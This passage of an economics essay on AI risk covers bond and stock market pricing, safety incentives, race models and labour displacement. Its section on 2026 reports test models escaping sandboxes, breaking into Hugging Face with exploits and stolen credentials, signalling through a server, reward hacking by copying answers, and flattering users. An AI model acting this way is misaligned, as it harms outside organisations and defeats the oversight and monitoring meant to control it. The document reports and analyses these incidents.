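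Studies of individuals give some support to the theory's claim that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. But Chow and colleagues found almost no evidence on how interest rates respond when everyone is threatened.

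### What bond yields did when new models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. The releases ran from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. A yield is the interest rate an investor earns by buying a bond at its current price.

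Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some long-term bonds, the fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates. They also kept the real release dates and shifted the bond data forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. Separately, they sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later.

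The table gives the p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a movement this large. A low p-value is evidence of a real link. All the p-values account for the many different bonds in the study.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted bond data | 8.0% | 15.0% |
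| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Shifted bond data | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Shifted bond data | 100% | 100% |

The link is fairly convincing over the shorter period and for releases that suggested faster progress. A third test, of whether yields fell most where forecasts moved most, gave a similar result. It found a strong relationship over 15 days and none over 30.

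But yields fell, whereas the formula predicts that good news about AI progress would raise them. To explain the fall in a simple model, each release would have had to reduce expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or reduce the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, which is hard to believe because the yearly chance would have had to start at 2.9 percent or more. A chance that high would by itself have pushed real rates well above the 1.6 percent that investors could earn at the end of 2022.

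Andrews and Farboodi also tested the extinction explanation. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, the ratio between the two prices changed for longer-term bonds. The evidence is only moderately strong, but it suggests that something other than the fear of extinction affected prices.

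Several other explanations fit a fall in yields. AI may make owners of technology shares richer and buyers of safe bonds poorer, so the bond buyers expect to be worse off and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which this pushes the safe interest rate close to zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Wealthy people also save a larger share of their income, so an AI boom could add to the supply of savings. Finally, faster growth could help the American government repay its debts, making its bonds safer. However, the price of insurance against a government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

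Theory offers little help in choosing between them. An earlier model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates substantially. Interpretations of the bond data also conflict. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) took an early version of the study to mean that markets did not believe in it, but the revised version concludes that investors may take the possibility seriously.

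The pattern may also depend on which models are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Since the technology is much the same in both groups, investors may be reacting to who will profit from it, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Either explanation is a serious problem for using bond yields to measure the danger of AI.

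### What stock prices add

Stocks might be a better place to look, because investors can tell AI companies apart from others. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they discussed. Shen measured which shares rose and fell with each type of news, and whether investors earned higher returns for holding them.

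Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it earned about 0.5 percent a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known risks. This effect probably has little to do with misinformation itself, since the news peaked when governments passed or proposed AI laws. Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy was. Coverage of AI safety failures never formed a distinct enough group to test, so the study does not show whether stock prices reflect the risk of a catastrophe.

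High prices for AI shares could also coexist with fear of AI. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote to the economist Andrew Chen's specification, investors buy AI shares as protection against losing their livelihoods to AI. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50 percent larger but halves an ordinary household's share of it. The household is left with 75 percent of what it had before (0.5 × 1.5), while AI companies grow. If such a leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, investors pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends as for other dividends.

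The more likely the leap is to kill everyone, however, the less AI shares are worth as protection, because nobody would be left to collect the dividends. A boom in AI shares is therefore compatible with considerable worry about jobs, but it does not measure the risk of extinction.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A trader who foresees a copper shortage buys copper and sells it at a profit when the price rises. The purchase raises the price, which signals the expected shortage to everyone else. Traders who are often right also grow richer, so their opinions influence prices more over time.

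Someone who correctly foresees human extinction has little chance to profit from it. An insurance policy against extinction would be worthless because neither the insurer nor the customer would survive. A pessimist can bet against long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues calculate that a rise of 3 percentage points would cut the value of a fund of very long-term bonds by about 60 percent. But the bet pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to enjoy the money, and Chow and colleagues accept that a sudden catastrophe would leave no such time.

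The other option is to borrow and spend now. Suppose a pessimist believes that humanity has a 5 percent chance of dying out each year and can borrow $100,000 for ten years at a real rate of 2 percent. The debt will grow to about $122,000, but the pessimist sees only a 60 percent chance of being alive to repay it, so the expected repayment is about $73,000, less than the amount borrowed. The whole gain comes from spending earlier, though, and a second holiday is usually worth less than the first. Banks also want collateral, and a pessimist who survives still owes $122,000. Few people will borrow enough on these terms to move the world's interest rates. Those who are right never become richer than those who are wrong, so investors cannot use profits to judge whose forecasts to trust.

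Even a correct price would do little to reward people who reduce the danger. In principle, an investor could buy long-term bonds, pay for safety research, and profit when rates fell because the world had become safer. This would work only if bond prices already included the risk and other investors recognised that the research had reduced it. The research would also be a public good, since it would benefit everyone else who owned bonds.

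### Are calm markets evidence against doom?

The argument from calm markets is that investors would have noticed if catastrophe were likely. Prices have sometimes revealed government secrets. Shares in lithium producers rose 461 percent after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, and the economist Armen Alchian inferred from the rise that the bombs contained lithium. Chow and colleagues regard market prices as good evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, though they offer their argument as one model among several.

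The lithium traders could collect within months, so their example is a poor guide to how markets would price extinction. It is a better guide to how markets would price rapid growth, because an investor who foresees a boom will be around to enjoy the profits. But the evidence is unclear even for growth. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates.

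Calm markets are stronger evidence against large risks than small ones. If investors expected a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the yearly risk would be about 7 percent and real rates would be roughly 7 points higher, an unmistakable rise. The rates that Chow and colleagues studied showed no such rise, so investors as a group clearly did not expect a risk that large.

A 10 percent chance of extinction over thirty years amounts to about 0.35 percent a year, and would raise real rates by about a third of a percentage point. In 2022, the 30-year real rate rose by 2 points, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. If investors agreed with the many AI researchers who put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more, nobody could tell from bond yields. Calm markets are therefore some evidence against the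 most extreme predictions, but almost none against risks of the size that most of the worried researchers describe.

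## Safety work at AI companies: what competition rewards

An AI company might profit from preventing an AI disaster, even though investors who foresee one can hardly profit from it. A manufacturer who found a way to use less copper kept the savings, and similarly, a company whose AI models behave reliably can expect to sell more of them. The company's incentive to prevent a fault depends on who would notice the fault and who would suffer from it.

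### Faults that customers notice

One of the main alignment methods also made chatbots worth paying for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method, and OpenAI adopted it without a law requiring it to. OpenAI reported in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been.

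Customers can also get a fault fixed quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. They posted examples online, and within three days OpenAI began to withdraw the update. It already had a substitute in the previous version.

But customers had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI later explained that it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users can tell at once that an answer is pleasant but may need weeks to find out that it was bad advice, so their approval is an unreliable guide even to their own interests.

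### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face was not part of. According to OpenAI (2026), the models could install software packages through an internal server but had no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software, reached a machine that was online, and got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

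OpenAI admitted in a technical report that it had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, a team at the company had seen models reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about models using a software server as a message board, and the staff on duty let the test continue.

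The report also found that OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behaviour. One model that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. The training rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the model completed them, much as the thumbs-up ratings had rewarded pleasant answers whether or not they were right.

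Hugging Face announced the break-in about a week before OpenAI confirmed, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI had described another model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions both incidents. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Someone had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, so those models had not escaped it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)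 also acknowledges.

On 14 August Anthropic said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had slowed down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets out new rules for isolating and monitoring models. If staff are alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

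Under the new rules, a single compromised program should not be enough to give a model access to the internet. Many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability, were to stay paused until they met the new standard. Axios also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks and mostly dates from 2023.

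Governments moved more slowly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both.

### Customers, reputation, law and conscience

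Customers probably had little to do with OpenAI's pause, because the break-ins harmed outsiders and the pause delayed products that customers wanted. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it watches. It told a reporter that it would not pass this cost directly to customers (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*), so it evidently did not expect them to pay extra for the monitoring. Anthropic did find a safeguard to sell. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, alongside its response to the incidents, the company launched a service that watches for misuse without keeping customers' data. The service protects businesses that use Claude, but it would not have protected the three organisations that Claude broke into.

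If anything, investors were pressing OpenAI to go faster. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. A pause does more harm to a company that is already behind, so OpenAI's pause is better evidence that it took the danger seriously. Liu also mentions online commenters who suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they were right.

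OpenAI's reputation mattered most among its own staff. Its head of safety systems and other senior safety researchers had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more would have gone without a pause. Good researchers are scarce and can work for a rival, so a company that loses their trust risks losing them. This gives companies a market incentive to take safety seriously, but only as long as researchers care about safety and have somewhere safer to work.

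The law had some influence before the break-ins. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. The Alabama subpoena cannot have caused the August pause, because it came later, but OpenAI may have expected government scrutiny. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders was already threatening action in the Senate.

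Conscience is harder to observe, and the best sign of it may be Anthropic's fourth disclosure, made in September, which reported a January break-in that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. But Anthropic discovered the January break-in while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, so it also had reason to expect that someone else would find it. The search supports Julian Simon's followers, because AI helped to deal with a problem it had caused, reading more transcripts in a few weeks than any human team could have.

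### Why capability pays better than defence

The companies acted after a visible failure that everyone survived. Economists worry more about work that has to come before a much larger failure. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, set out the problem in a May 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He treats the probability of extinction as a function of two stocks:

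probability of extinction = f(A, D)

Here A is dangerous capability, such as more powerful and autonomous models, and D is defensive capacity, such as alignment research, testing and monitoring. The probability rises with A and falls with D. Efforts to reduce the risk can therefore slow the growth of A or speed up the growth of D.

The risk can increase even while defence is improving. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent multiplied by A/D, and both stocks start at 1. If A doubles every year and D grows by 50 percent a year, the risk after five years is 0.1% × (2/1.5)⁵, or about 0.42 percent. The yearly risk would have roughly quadrupled, even though safety work had raised D to about 7.6 times its starting level.

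Leigh expects A to grow faster because companies keep most of the gains from a more capable model, while the gains from safety work go largely to other people. Rivals can copy a published safety method. Other countries benefit without paying, and people not yet born have the most at stake but cannot buy anything. Voters also rarely reward a minister for preventing a disaster.

Suppose a reliable way of keeping models inside their test environments would cost $300 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $100 million. The method would be worth $500 million to the industry, but a company that developed and published it would gain only $100 million, so none would develop it alone. Keeping the method secret would gain the company no more and would leave the other four exposed. The company could try to sell licences, but buyers would struggle to judge a method whose value lies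 in preventing rare accidents. The five companies could share the cost at $60 million each, and an agreement is possible because there are so few of them. They would still not take into account the benefit to everyone outside the industry.

Safety work is only partly a public good. Making a model follow instructions improves the product, and the developer can charge for the improvement. Checking whether a model might behave differently in circumstances that customers never see adds little to sales. A market may therefore supply plenty of the first kind of work and very little of the second, though researchers call both alignment.

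### How much safety would be worth buying

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much safety spending is justified, which matters if markets buy too little. It starts from the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, this comes to about 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

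This calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk. Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes only part of it, with diminishing returns. Where some spending is worthwhile, the best amount satisfies

share of income spent / share kept = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and puts it at 180 or more. With an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of only 0.1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.001 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

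Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran the model ten million times, varying the extinction risk from 0 to 2 percent and the share of it that spending could remove from none to all. Without counting any benefit to future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent. In Jones's central case, the first dollar of spending brings about three dollars of benefit. If the spending were only a fifth as effective, that dollar would bring 60 cents and would not be worth spending.

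The case for heavy spending therefore depends on whether researchers have useful things to do with the money and on the size of the risk. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 percent, average recommended spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the recommendation was zero in only 12.8 percent of the runs.

Public figures on actual spending are old or partial. Faster, Please!, a newsletter on technology and growth, puts AI safety spending in 2020 at $50 million. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion. Even if safety spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, it would be less than 2 percent of that $300 billion. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead for monitoring is more recent, but it covers only one kind of safety work at one company.

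Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a society should build AI that outperforms people at every valuable task. In their model, such AI takes over decisions permanently. People enjoy enormous wealth if its goals match human interests, but may die out, at once or later, if they do not. A planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and, if some risk remained, would often prefer not to build the AI.

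That last result depends on how much people value extra wealth. In one common formula, each doubling of consumption adds half as much to wellbeing as the one before. All the later doublings together add only as much as the first, so no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial risk of death. In earlier work, Jones found that if every doubling adds the same amount instead, people would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. They would also accept large risks under the first formula if AI halved death rates from disease. Many researchers would also find Growiec and Prettner's assumption that AI will take over too pessimistic. The case for more safety spending doesn't depend on that assumption, since Jones reaches a similar conclusion without it.

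### Companies that race against their own interests

A company that expects an AI catastrophe to destroy it along with everyone else has some reason to be careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why this may not be enough. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build human-level AI, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value.

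A simplified example shows how the last result can happen, even though it sounds irrational. Suppose ten equal firms are racing. The winner will gain $50 billion if all goes well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion, whether or not it raced.

| Choice or result | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the AI | | $0 |
| The firm wins for certain | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 | −$10 billion |
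| The firm races with the others | 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 | −$37 billion |
| The firm drops out and the others continue | −0.4 × 100 | −$40 billion |

Every firm would be better off if nobody raced, but any firm that drops out alone loses $3 billion. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI executives call for regulation while building the technology as fast as they can. The study also finds that simply restricting firms' resources can backfire, and that giving each firm more may improve safety when there are few firms.

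Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might matter. In the paper's scenario, three AI companies take their models from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and a catastrophe on the way would destroy all three. If they race, the process takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the research pace that is best for the three together, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. That pace counts only the companies' own interests, so even selfish companies would want to go much more slowly if they could bind one another to do so.

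Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, and sets the model's competitive pressure to reproduce that speed. The gap between racing and agreement is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. The gap also depends on safety researchers learning steadily over time. In the model, each extra year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If researchers learn mainly by studying the most advanced AI systems, a delay would help much less.

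In this model, giving safety research more computing reduces the risk of catastrophe less than slowing down does. If every company raised safety's share of its computing from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan assumes that five times the computing makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, because much of the learning depends on time.

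Economists disagree about what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that when a firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partly. OpenAI's August pause is little evidence for either view, because Anthropic had said four days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and OpenAI made no lasting commitment that might have changed Anthropic's plans. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure.

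Danger can also make companies more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the disaster risk, the pace of safety progress and current profits are all low, the firms always race. If all three are high, they advance only as fast as safety improves, even without a law, because they have too much to lose. OpenAI, which is losing billions of dollars, fits the high-profit case poorly, though investors clearly expect profits later. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what their models can do. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper on a similar race, the firms also need to trust each other. If each thinks the other is fairly likely to be irrational, they race until disaster strikes.

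In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between a safe option and a faster, unsafe one. They often chose the unsafe option, even when their own risk could reach 90 percent. An experimental game is only modest evidence about company boards, but this one shows that a personal stake in safety doesn't always make people slow down.

A smaller disaster might change companies' behaviour before a large one happens. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that such a disaster would not slow the race unless developers had to bear the cost, because the prize for winning would remain. The Hugging Face break-in slowed OpenAI for some weeks, which counts against the simplest version of this claim. But it did not end the race, and Axios observed in August that neither company was stopping.

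On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By contrast, the Montreal Protocol limited how much every CFC producer could make, so a cautious producer lost no sales to a careless one. In Gan's model the accord leaves the race as fast as before, though its audits could make each company's work safer.

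### When faster growth lowers the risk

In all these models, speed is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the best case that speed can be safer. Their argument is close to Simon's. If some technology is already dangerous, stopping progress leaves that danger in place forever, while new inventions may remove it. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of survival is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, the chance rises to 78 percent. If progress stops halfway through, the annual risk continues and the chance of survival falls toward zero.

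Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety. A poor society may accept a dangerous technology because it badly needs the income, while a rich one gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on protection. Risk may then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, as air pollution did in many countries as they grew richer. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Above that rate, faster growth adds to the risk.

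The argument works only if dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. In one of its examples, danger grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, while safeguards divide it by (1 + t)². The risk then falls quickly enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If faster progress makes the danger grow in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5 and the safeguards improve no faster than before, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain. This is Leigh's worry about A outrunning D. AI companies have much stronger reasons to speed up dangerous technologies than protective ones.

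Speed also brings no benefit if the danger comes from taking each new step. If every new generation of AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, ten generations carry a risk of nearly 10 percent whether they take ten years or one. Stopping early would reduce that risk. If haste leaves less time for testing, faster progress raises the total risk by making each step more dangerous. The break-ins in 2026 happened while companies were testing new models, so at least part of the danger from AI comes from taking new steps. If technology never becomes safer at any level, catastrophe is certain no matter how fast it advances.

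The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 draft of the theory because it tied risk to consumption. He argued that the growth of technology probably drives the worst risks, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their later model withstands his criticism, and in that model risk does rise directly with technology. But the turn to safety still depends on a planner who gives up some consumption to protect everyone, and in practice that planner would have to be a government or a group of governments.

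Governments also face competition. In an online discussion of the theory from 2019, also titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant pointed out that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how much they consume. A country that can afford almost any safety measure can still refuse one that might let a rival get ahead.

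## Human labour: when people are what the market replaces

Few customers pay for AI safety, but employers regularly pay for labour and notice when a cheaper alternative appears. Replacing a person with a less expensive AI system saves the employer money and may lower prices for customers. Substitution works for labour as it did for copper cable.

The blog post *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Rhymes* predicts little harm from the replacement of human labour. It describes how high prices defeated the famine forecasts and applies the lesson to programmers. Compilers and other tools made software cheaper to write, people wanted more of it, and programmers ended up with more work. Machines also increased the demand for horses for much of the nineteenth century, but that effect did not last.

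### What happened to the horses

According to an account from the University of Pennsylvania, mechanisation at first increased America's need for horses because more kinds of work required their power. Horses pulled the new reapers and mowers, for example. By 1910 American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

The petrol engine took over farm horses' tasks one at a time. The first tractors weighed 10 tons or more and could plough a field but not weed between rows of growing corn. Ploughing needed so much power that many farmers kept one or two extra horses for it, and tractors could replace those horses first. In 1925 International Harvester released a lighter model with high ground clearance that could also weed. In 1934 it began selling one small enough for a farmer who owned a single mule. Each improvement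 removed another task that displaced horses could have moved to.

American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (census figures reported by Southeast AgNet, 2026). Over roughly the same period, the number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million to less than 3.4 million in 1958 (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). About two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days a year.

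The average value of a farm horse fell from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40 in 1939, according to *1938* (2013), a blog post that gives no source for its figures. But a lower purchase price could not keep horses in work, because a horse also needs food, a stable and care. If its work is worth $80 a year and its upkeep costs $100, a farmer loses $20 a year even if the horse was free. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that there was always a wage at which every English horse could have kept its job, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

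White estimates that the United States would have been almost 10 percent poorer in 1955 without the tractor. Horses and mules had been eating more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow. The market replaced them with tractors, as Simon would have expected, and people gained. But by 1956 nearly half of the horses leaving farms became animal food, mostly for cats and dogs.

Millions of farm workers also lost their work to the tractor, but they found other jobs, many in factories and offices, because they could learn tasks that no machine could yet do. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* argues that horses ran out of such tasks once engines became a general substitute for them, and that people could run out too if AI becomes a general substitute for human workers. A follow-up comment concedes that AI might also make people's upkeep cheaper, which weakens the comparison. Unlike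 horses, people also own property, vote and decide for themselves whether to have children, and those differences matter a great deal later in the argument.

### How the cost of AI limits a wage

Suppose a clerk checks ten insurance claims an hour for $30, or $3 a claim. If an AI system does equally good work for $1 a claim, an employer has no reason to pay the clerk more than $10 an hour. If the cost of the AI falls to 20 cents a claim, that limit falls to $2. The clerk would normally look for a better job, so the limit threatens wages in general only if AI can do the other jobs too. Economists who study this case call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI).

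A high wage usually attracts more workers, but training them takes years. A company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has the chips to run it. If each copy costs $2 an hour, including the chips, and earns $10, investors will keep adding copies until competition brings the earnings down to about $2. A person who does the same work at the same speed will then earn about $2 an hour, too little to cover food and rent in most rich countries.

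This is Malthus's argument with machines as the growing population. In his version, wages could not stay below human subsistence because hunger would reduce the number of workers. Machines don't need food, so investors can keep adding them as long as the wage covers electricity and hardware, even if people can't live on it.

The economist Robin Hanson put this into a standard growth model in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The jobs in his model depend on each other, so a computer that does one job well makes the people in the other jobs more valuable. Wages therefore rise while computers do only a few jobs. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall about as fast as the price of computers, even though the economy grows by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent. In one example, computers go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in only four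 years.

*The economics of transformative AI* summarises a talk in which Anton Korinek, another economist, similarly expects wages to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. If either of them is right, rising wages in the early years are poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, asks what else would have to grow along with the AI workers. The answer depends on a production function like this one:

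Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land and other resources in fixed supply. The exponents are invented for this example. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which here is 0.6 × Y/L.

| What changes | Wage, as a share of the old wage |
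|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 40% |
| 10 times the labour and capital | 79% |
| 10 times the labour and capital, and technology 50% better | 119% |
| 10 times the labour, capital and land | 100% |

Wages fall sharply if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they use. Better technology can more than offset this, and Barnett thinks it probably will for many years. But physical limits must eventually slow technical progress, and after that the shortage of land and energy would push wages down. He guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. Physical limits may matter only in the very distant future, so the 20-year figure depends mostly on how fast AI workers multiply compared with everything else.

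### What economists reply

The most familiar reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specialising and trading even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI that costs $2 an hour can write 100 reports or draw 10 designs an hour, while a person can write one report or draw half a design. Competition sets the price at 2 cents for a report and 20 cents for a design. The AI gives up ten reports for each design it draws and the person gives up only two, so the person should draw designs. That raises the person's wage from 2 cents an hour to 10, which is still far too little to live on. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts it, no law of economics guarantees that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay above any given level.

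In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) makes a better historical argument. The supply of human labour has grown enormously, and people are perfect substitutes for other people, yet wages have risen because technology and capital grew faster. He expects AI to speed up technical progress while remaining only a partial substitute for human workers. Barnett accepts this for the near future. They disagree about whether AI will stay a partial substitute, which the history of human wages cannot settle.

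Some customers may also insist on a person. If they keep spending a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide, wages in Hanson's model rise with the whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that many services are safe in this way. Many people would prefer a human therapist to an AI of the same quality, but fewer would if the AI were far better, never tired and available at any hour.

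Restrepo nevertheless reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages than Barnett. He assumes that AI can do all useful work but uses valuable computing power to do it. A person who does a task frees the computing power that AI would have used, and the wage settles at or below the value of that computing power. He then shows that total wages cannot be lower than they were before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a town without AI, they could produce as much as they did before AGI, using their old tools and methods. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, the move would increase total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its workers as productively as it can.

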